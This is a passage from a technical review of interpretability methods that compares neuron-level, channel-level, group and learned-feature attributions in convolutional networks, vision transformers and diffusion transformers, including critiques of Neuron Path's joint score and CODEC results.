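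Only interactions among three or more neurons can cause a gap. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) derives the same kind of remainder for groups of input features and suggests using it to measure how strongly a model combines features from different groups.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the gap disappears under two conditions. Adding up individual Shapley values gives the same result as scoring the groups directly if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence is necessary because the method estimates missing inputs from the known ones. When an experimenter instead replaces missing activations with fixed values, the first condition is enough. The last block of ResNet-50 meets that condition because the class score is a weighted sum over channels,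 but earlier blocks generally don't.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing the scores of individual features in each group, because the sums aren't proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. With 50 features in five groups, scoring the groups directly reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. This reduction is a good reason to score channels directly when using Shapley values, but it doesn't apply to gradient methods, which score all the neurons in one pass.

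*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives formulas for two other ways to extend the Shapley value to a group. The "merge" version treats the group as one player and gives A 1/2. The "union" version divides each term by the number of individual units in it and gives the group one share if any of its members takes part. This gives A 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. A paper that reports "the Shapley value of a channel" therefore needs to specify which definition it uses.

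The Banzhaf value only partly solves this problem. It averages a unit's marginal contribution over all possible sets of the other units, weighting each set equally. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), it is the only value of its kind for which two units' scores always sum to the score they get when merged into one. In the example, a₁ and a₂ get 1/4 each, and A as a single unit gets 1/2. The guarantee doesn't extend to merging more than two units at once. If A had three interchangeable neurons, each would get 1/8, a total of 3/8, while A would still get 1/2. The Banzhaf value also lacks completeness, since the scores of the three neurons in the original example total 5/4.

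Trained networks do have such interactions. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed pairs of units from a small fully connected network and found that removing some pairs had a larger effect than the two separate removals combined. Morcos and colleagues explain how dropout could encourage this. A network can become robust to dropout by copying information to several units, but it needs only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training, and it fails once all the copies are removed.

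### Four tests of faithfulness

The most common test removes one unit at a time and compares the effect with that unit's score. Conductance's correlation of 0.79 in GoogLeNet came from a test of this kind on filters. In the example, a method that assigns zero to both a₁ and a₂ would pass the neuron-level test perfectly, even though channel A is essential.

A broader test removes many sets of units and compares each effect with the sum of the removed units' scores, as in the comparison that COAR won. No neuron scores can pass this test in the example. Removing a₁, a₂ or both costs 0, 0 or 1. If the scores are p₁ and p₂, the total error for these three removals is

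$$|p_1| + |p_2| + |1 - p_1 - p_2| \;\ge\; 1$$

Channel scores have this problem too. Removing A, B or both lowers the output by 1 each time, and any two channel scores also have a total error of at least 1. Channel scores account for the interaction inside A but not the one between A and B.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for input features. For certain polynomials, even the best scores for single features have a total error over all subsets that grows rapidly with the number of features. Part of this growth occurs because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. More usefully, the paper also proves that scores for suitable groups of features can reduce the error to zero, and that a polynomial never needs more groups than it has terms.

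The example has three terms, so three groups are enough: {a₁, b} and {a₂, b} with scores of 1, and {a₁, a₂, b} with a score of −1. The predicted effect of a removal is the sum of the scores of all groups that lose a member. Removing a₁ gives 1 − 1 = 0, and removing A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, both correct. Each group contains neurons from both channels. The theory therefore supports scoring groups, but not channels in particular, and in a real network the right groups are unknown.

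Removal in ranked order takes out the highest-scoring units first and measures how quickly the output falls, so it needs only a ranking of the units. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applied this test to channels in four networks, using about 20 layers of each and 100 predictions. Results varied strongly between layers because shortcut connections let information bypass some of them. A neuron ranking from one layer therefore cannot be compared with a channel ranking from another. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* makes a similar point about heatmaps and compares methods only at the same layer.

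The last test keeps the top units and replaces everything else. Arora and colleagues scale the result so that 1 means the kept units fully preserve the output and 0 means they do no better than replacing everything:

$$\text{keep-only score} = \frac{S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

They also run the reverse test, removing the chosen units and keeping the rest, which should give a result near 0. They call this "completeness", in a different sense from the one used here. In the example, a₁ and b pass both tests, because they are enough to produce the score and it cannot be produced without b. A circuit of whole channels would have to include all three neurons. The neuron circuit is smaller, but it does not show that a₂ could have replaced a₁.

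### Using channels to check a heatmap

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, use channel removal to detect a different failure. The insertion test, a common test of pixel heatmaps, starts with a black image, reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records the average probability of the class. A heatmap can score well on this test even if the partly revealed image activates different detectors from those the network used to recognise the original photograph.

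To show this, they built an optimiser that searches directly for a heatmap with a high insertion score. They then checked whether each heatmap's score depended on the original channels:

1. On the intact photograph, set to zero the channel in the last convolutional block whose removal lowers the class probability most.
2. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen by half.
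3. Run the insertion test again with all of these channels set to zero, and divide the new score by the old one.

A low value of this ratio, ρ, means that the heatmap's score depends on channels that supported the original prediction. The table shows results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The RISE method scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image.

| Heatmap | VGG-16: insertion score | VGG-16: ρ | ResNet-50: insertion score | ResNet-50: ρ |
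|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Unconstrained optimiser | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

The optimiser got the best insertion scores, but removing the channels left about 80% of each score intact. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG-16 left almost the whole score intact, with ρ near 0.995 for all methods, so the number of channels can't explain the drop. The optimiser also had the highest ρ at all three VGG-16 layers and all three stopping points that Zhang and McMillan tried. In another test, it could get an all-black image classified as the requested class for 94.7% of classes in VGG-16 and 97.1% in ResNet-50.

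This is convincing evidence that a good output score can come from the wrong internal route. But ρ depends on how one chooses and removes the channels. Replacing them with their means sometimes gave ratios above 1, which are hard to interpret. In the vision transformer DeiT-Small, where Zhang and McMillan removed tokens instead of channels, the optimiser's ratio of 0.453 was no higher than those of two established methods.

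The study uses channels only to test heatmaps, so it doesn't show that channel scores are better than neuron scores. Someone could repeat it with single neurons, but the step-by-step search would have to consider 25,088 neurons in VGG-16's last block instead of 512 channels. The search could also stall on redundant neurons, since removing either a₁ or a₂ alone has no effect.

### The closest comparisons come from language models

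No published study seems to compare neuron scores with channel scores in a vision network while removing equal numbers of activations. The nearest equivalent is *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, which compares scores for connections at each token position with scores summed over positions. In GPT-2 small, it ranked connections once by signed sums over positions, in which positive and negative scores can cancel, and once by sums of absolute values. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, which is too large to be sampling noise, since rankings from the same method on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%.

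On a task about the order of years, circuits that selected connections separately at each position were about as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude more connections. If an ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every position when only one position needs it, some of this difference in size is automatic. Still, the result shows that selecting connections by position can make a circuit much smaller without making it less faithful.

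Arora and colleagues provide further evidence for small units. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the right verb form, such as "is" or "are", and counted each neuron separately at each token position. About 200 neurons counted this way were enough for nearly perfect results on both the keep-only test and its reverse. They compared these neurons with sparse-autoencoder features and with individual values elsewhere in the model, such as attention-layer outputs, but not with the same neurons grouped over all positions.

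Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found the opposite problem, that the effect of removing a single unit can be too small to measure. He removed neurons from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the change in its loss on its reasoning text. He then split the data in half and checked whether the units ranked in the same order on both halves.

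| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For single neurons, the median effect was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that Mishra estimated rounding alone could produce. The single-neuron effects also did not sum to the effect of removing neurons together. He tested 50 groups of 100 neurons, and removing the whole group increased the loss for 45 of them, but the sum of the single-neuron effects was negative for all 50.

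Mishra attributes this to neurons cancelling each other. That may be part of it, but random cancellation would probably have made some of the fifty sums positive, and all of them were negative. This looks more like a small consistent error that accumulates over 100 measurements. His gradient-based estimates for single neurons also failed his own accuracy check, with a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects of removing the neurons. All the neuron results come from one model family.

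Mishra's results apply to vision only in a limited way. In those experiments, a neuron is a hidden unit at all token positions, which corresponds to a channel in a vision network, so a group of 100 neurons is more like 100 channels than the neurons of one channel. The results therefore suggest that even a whole channel can be too small to measure reliably, but they don't compare one position with many.

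The threshold of 100 probably doesn't carry over either, since Zhou and colleagues measured large effects on single classes from removing one channel in AlexNet. Numerical precision matters too. Mishra used a 16-bit format in which numbers near 12 are 0.0625 apart, so the floppy-ear neuron's effect of 0.06 on a labrador score of 12 would be about one rounding step. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers near 12 are about a millionth apart.

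The split-half check is well worth using in vision for both neuron and channel scores. But it only measures whether scores are repeatable, and even a perfectly repeatable score can be wrong. It also favors larger groups, because their effects stand out more from the noise.

### How to compare the levels fairly

A fair comparison of neuron and channel scores would use the same network, layer, photographs and attribution method for both. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution scores have meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, the path and the definition of an absent feature. If the neuron scores used a black image as the baseline and the channel scores used zero, any difference between them might be due entirely to the baselines.

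A fair comparison must also remove the same number of activations with each method. Removing one channel from the last block of ResNet-50 changes up to 49 activations, so it should be compared with removing 49 neurons, not one. Many of the channel's neurons may already be zero, so the comparison should also match the number of active neurons or the total activation removed.

Random controls should have the same shape as the units they are compared with: random neurons from anywhere in the layer for neuron scores, and random whole channels for channel scores. In the last block of ResNet-50, both controls lower the labrador score by about 0.006 on average, because the effects of removing individual neurons add up. In earlier layers the two averages may differ, and the difference would show how much the shape of the removal alone matters.

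Ranked removal would still favour neurons, because there are far more ways to pick any 49 neurons than to pick one channel. It is better to choose the removals independently of the scores, then test both kinds of score on both kinds of removal. For whole channels, an experimenter can add up the neuron scores and compare the sum with the channel score. For scattered neurons, the experimenter has to divide each channel score among its neurons, for instance in proportion to their activations. Neuron scores are worth the extra detail if they predict scattered removals better without doing worse on whole channels.

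The last block of ResNet-50 would be a poor place for this test. With activation times gradient and a baseline of zero, both kinds of score would predict the effect of every removal exactly, because all the neurons in a channel have the same gradient. An earlier block, or the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, could reveal a difference between them.

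## Neurons and channels in vision transformers

A vision transformer also has a block of activations, with tokens in place of positions and hidden dimensions in place of channels. The analogy works well for the feed-forward modules, where each unit applies the same weights to every token. It is weaker elsewhere in the network, and some researchers prefer to score learned features instead of neurons or channels.

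### Tokens as positions, hidden dimensions as channels

The standard model ViT-B/16 turns a 224 × 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patch tokens, each made up of 768 numbers. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final values are the input to the classifier. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 transformer blocks. In each block, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token separately. Both modules add their outputs to the token's 768 numbers, and this running total is called the residual stream.

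The first layer of the feed-forward module computes

$$a[t,j] = f\Big(b_j + \sum_i W_{ji}\, x[t,i]\Big)$$

where x[t, i] is number i of token t and f is a nonlinearity similar to a ReLU. This is the formula for a convolutional filter that covers a single position. The weights depend on the unit j but not on the token t, so each unit is one detector with 197 activations. Papers on transformers usually call the unit a neuron, but in the terms used here it is a channel, and a neuron is its activation at one token.

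| Place in one block of ViT-B/16 | Channels | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward hidden layer | 3,072 | 605,184 |
| Attention output, before the final mixing step | 768 | 151,296 |
| Residual stream at the end of the block | 768 | 151,296 |

Setting one feed-forward neuron to zero can mean changing 197 numbers, one for each token. Summing attributions over tokens has the same advantages and drawbacks as summing them over the positions in a convolutional channel.

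### Where the analogy breaks down

In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on a fixed patch of the image. In a transformer, every token can receive information from every other token in the first block, and the image determines how much. After a few blocks, the token for the labrador's ear may also contain information about the grass, so a high score at that token doesn't necessarily mean that the ear mattered.

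At the end of the transformer's last block, only the class token affects the score, so the other 196 tokens all have zero attribution. In the last block of ResNet-50, by contrast, all 49 positions of a channel have the same gradient.

Transformers also lack the built-in spatial structure of convolutions. A convolutional filter moves across the image in small steps, but the patches of ViT-B/16 don't overlap. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a feature in the first block that responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but not to corners that fall across several patches. Shifting the photograph by a few pixels could therefore change which features respond.

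Other features in the early blocks respond to particular rows, columns or patches, whatever the image shows. The paper finds them by measuring the mutual information between a feature's firing and the patch's position, keeping features that score above 0.05. This threshold is too high for the most specific detectors. A feature that always fired on the same one of the 196 patches and never on the others would score only 0.032 in nats, or 0.046 in bits.

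### Neuron Path

In Neuron Path, Wang and colleagues looked for a chain of feed-forward channels, one in each block, that together have a large effect on the prediction. They first scored each channel separately with integrated gradients, raising it from zero to its actual activation. For each image, they kept the five highest-scoring channels and counted how many came from each block.

A supervised ViT-B/16 and MAE-B/16 have almost the same architecture, but MAE-B/16 first learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. The two models had almost opposite distributions of high-scoring channels, so blocks with many in one model tended to have few in the other. This suggests that training, and not only architecture, determines where the influential channels are.

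Wang and colleagues conclude that a method should select at least one channel from every block, because information has to pass through them all. But the residual stream can carry information past a feed-forward module, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Selecting a channel from every block guarantees a complete path even if some blocks hardly matter.

### An error in the joint score

To score several channels together, Wang and colleagues raise them all from zero to their actual activations and integrate the gradients. If F is the probability of the correct class and ā_n is the actual activation of channel n, the standard formula for integrated gradients gives the group

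$$\sum_n \bar a_n \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_n}\,d\alpha = F(\bar a) - F(0)$$

where α is the fraction of the way from zero. The printed definition of their joint attribution score is different:

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n \bar a_n\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha$$

It multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, so each activation is also multiplied by the gradients of other channels. The table shows the effect for two channels with activations of 2 and 1.

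| Function | Sum of activations | Sum of gradients | Joint score | Actual change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = w₁ − w₂ | 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F = w₁ + w₂ | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6 | 3 |

The experiments seem to use the printed formula too. The reported score for the larger model, ViT-L/32, is 1.0086, but a probability can't change by more than 1. An average change close to 1 would also mean that removing the path eliminated almost all correct predictions, but accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

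The error can affect which channels the search selects. The search picks the highest-scoring channel in the first block, then adds the channel in each later block that gives the highest joint score. Suppose the path so far has one channel, with activation 2 and gradient 0.5. Adding a channel with activation 10 and gradient 0 gives a joint score of 12 × 0.5 = 6, while adding one with activation 1 and gradient 0.5 gives 3 × 1 = 3. The search would choose the channel with zero gradient, although it has no effect on the output.

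The standard formula would avoid this, but it would also make the gradients unnecessary, because its total exactly equals the effect of setting the whole group to zero. Measuring that effect takes two runs of the network, one intact and one with the group set to zero.

### What removing the paths did

The removal results don't depend on the joint score being right, because they measure accuracy directly. Wang and colleagues set the channels in each image's path to zero, then did the same with channels chosen by two other methods, which also pick one channel per block. One picks the most active channel, and the other, Influence Pattern, follows gradients from the pixels through the network. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

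| Model | Channels removed | Most active | Influence Pattern | Neuron Path | Joint score of Neuron Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | 0.4078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | 0.6610 |
| ViT-L/32 | 24 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | 1.0086 |
| MAE-B/16 | 12 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | 0.0095 |

Neuron Path found more influential channels in every model. MAE's loss of 26.5 points is large for 12 of its 36,864 feed-forward channels. But MAE also had by far the lowest joint score, so the score can't be used to tell which model depends more on its path.

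Wang and colleagues didn't test removing the 12 channels that scored highest individually, so it is unclear whether scoring channels jointly, or requiring one from every block, improved the selection.

Doubling the activations in the paths raised accuracy by 2.0 to 7.3 points. This has limited practical use because the search uses the correct label to choose the channels, and anyone who already knows the label doesn't need a better prediction.

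The pruning experiment has a similar problem. For each class, Wang and colleagues used 40 images to choose five channels per block, then set all the other feed-forward channels to zero and tested the network on ten more images of that class. Accuracy was 54.1%, which they take as evidence that most channels are redundant. But the choice of channels depends on the class of the test image, so it can reveal the correct class. Accuracy was almost as high, at 53.2%, when they chose channels by activation strength.

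### CODEC on a transformer

Melander and colleagues applied CODEC, their method for finding groups of channels that contribute together, to all three places in the table of ViT-B's activations. This time they separated positive and negative scores before adding them up over tokens, and they called the results "pseudo-channels". They also explained the probability of the top class instead of its score before the softmax.

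They then repeated their removal test, which compares how much accuracy drops on a group's class and on another random class. As in ResNet-50, groups found from contributions worked better than groups found from activations, but removal was less effective overall than in convolutional networks.

The results differed between the three places:

- **Residual stream.** Removal mainly harmed the chosen class, and this became clearer in later blocks. With groups found from activations, removal in the later half of the network harmed other classes more than the chosen one.
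- **Feed-forward modules.** The effect was weaker, and it disappeared in the last block.
- **Attention modules.** The effect was weakest and appeared only in the deepest blocks. The 12 attention heads were hardly more specialised than random groups of dimensions.

The residual stream explains much of the weakness in the feed-forward and attention modules. Removing an entire module lowered performance by only about 10%, because the rest of the information bypassed it through the residual stream. For the same reason, the attributions in one module can't add up to the full change in the output.

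This can't explain the results for the residual stream itself, since no connection bypasses it. Melander and colleagues suggest that summing scores over tokens may not suit a network without built-in spatial structure. They also did little to adjust the autoencoder settings from ResNet-50, so the comparison may underestimate what CODEC can do on transformers.

Another possible reason is that the 768 dimensions of the residual stream may not be meaningful units. Each ResNet-50 block ends with a ReLU, which acts on each channel separately and so gives individual channels a special role. Arora and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Suppose two of its dimensions both hold 1 and the score is their sum, 2. Rotating the two dimensions by 45 degrees gives 1.41 and 0. Adjusting the later weights keeps the score at 2, but the attributions change from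 1 and 1 to 2 and 0. In a real transformer, layer normalisation slightly restricts such rotations, but the choice of dimensions is still largely arbitrary.

### Learned features as units

Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by learning which directions to use as units. For a token's activations x, the version in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

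TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. There are more features than dimensions, but only a few are active at a token, so each can specialise. The part of x that the reconstruction misses becomes an error term, which affects the output but has no interpretation.

The paper applied this to the residual streams of a supervised ViT, CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels. In a blind comparison, its authors and 16 people from outside the field found features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

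A feature has a separate activation at every token, so working with features still leaves a choice between single activations and sums. The paper averages these activations, partly to limit computation. One backward pass can then start from all the tokens of a feature at once, as it can from all the neurons of a channel. This makes linking features about 200 times faster, but links of opposite sign can cancel in the total. According to the paper's appendix, some links between tokens may be important, especially those involving the class token.

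The table compares the paper's feature circuits and neuron circuits in all three models by the percentage of the class score they preserved. "Neurons" here are dimensions of the residual stream, averaged over tokens.

| Model | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 24.9 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 24.7 | 42.8 | 27.5 | 85.1 |
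| CLIP | 25.0 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 82.3 |

Features did much better in all three models. In CLIP, the selected neurons were hardly better than random ones. This is strong evidence against using dimensions of the residual stream as units, but it doesn't show that feed-forward neurons would do as badly.

A removal experiment also supports the features. The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes that often appear with a misleading clue, such as graffiti on freight cars. For each class, they found the clue's feature in the circuit of a single photograph and removed that feature from the model. The model's score for distinguishing real members of these classes from images with only the clue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

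### Removing features in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies learned features in diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward module's output from its input. With transcoders, researchers can trace how features in one module affect features in another.

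The target they explain is one feature's input before its ReLU, at one position and one denoising step. They hold attention and normalisation fixed, so each earlier feature's attribution is its activation times a constant. Before pruning, the attributions of features, error terms and inputs add up exactly to the target, apart from a constant. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, so they sum each feature's attributions over positions. They note that this can hide cancellation, but keep a map of where each feature was active.

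After pruning, features accounted for 84% of the target in the text part of the model but only 46% in the image part, where error terms accounted for another 30%. An explanation based on image features can therefore leave out much of the computation.

To check the graphs, Mazur and colleagues suppressed a group of text features for "cat" in the main model, FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps. Annotators who didn't know which intervention they were judging found that suppressing the features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none of 36. This agrees with the graphs, where the text's influence declined from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last.

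Mazur and colleagues suppressed the features by multiplying their activations by −30. This is much stronger than ablation, since an activation of 2 becomes −60 instead of 0. An effect at this strength doesn't show that the model normally depends on the feature to the same degree. But the strength alone doesn't explain the effects, because in a related experiment on reflections, suppressing two low-ranked features just as strongly left all 85 images unchanged.

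A test on colours shows more clearly how useful the attributions are. The model often makes objects red even when the prompt asks for another colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red along with three other features, and they tried several ways of choosing those three.

| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
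| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's 5.4-point lead over joint activity wasn't statistically significant, although using the graph destroyed fewer objects. Both are ways of choosing learned features, so the comparison doesn't show whether feed-forward neurons could have done as well.

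### A stronger baseline from language models

Arora and colleagues argue that learned features have looked better than neurons partly because researchers compared them with the wrong neurons. Many studies of language models used the outputs of feed-forward modules, which go into the residual stream and have no privileged basis. The hidden activations inside the modules have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately.

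In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of module outputs. With integrated gradients, neurons still had a small disadvantage compared with sparse-autoencoder features. When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which uses modified gradients from layer-wise relevance propagation, neurons became as sparse a basis as the learned features. Using neurons also avoids training an autoencoder and interpreting an error term.

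This comparison rests on four versions of the verb-form task. For each version, Arora and colleagues selected the circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. They used existing autoencoders, and better ones might restore the advantage of features. But results from two Gemma 2 models also supported the finding, which is strong enough that new work on learned features should include hidden neurons as a baseline.

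Vision doesn't seem to have a matching test. The comparison in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closest, but it uses neurons from the residual stream and averages them over tokens. Neuron Path and CODEC score the right kind of activation, but neither compares individual feed-forward neurons with learned features. Such a test would score all 605,184 hidden neurons in each block of ViT-B/16 separately, correct the noisy gradients, and compare circuits of these neurons with circuits of features in the same model.

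Neurons might do worse in that test than they did in Llama, because ViT-B/16 has the older, ungated kind of feed-forward module. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated modules, in which one set of activations multiplies another, may have made language models' neurons sparser.
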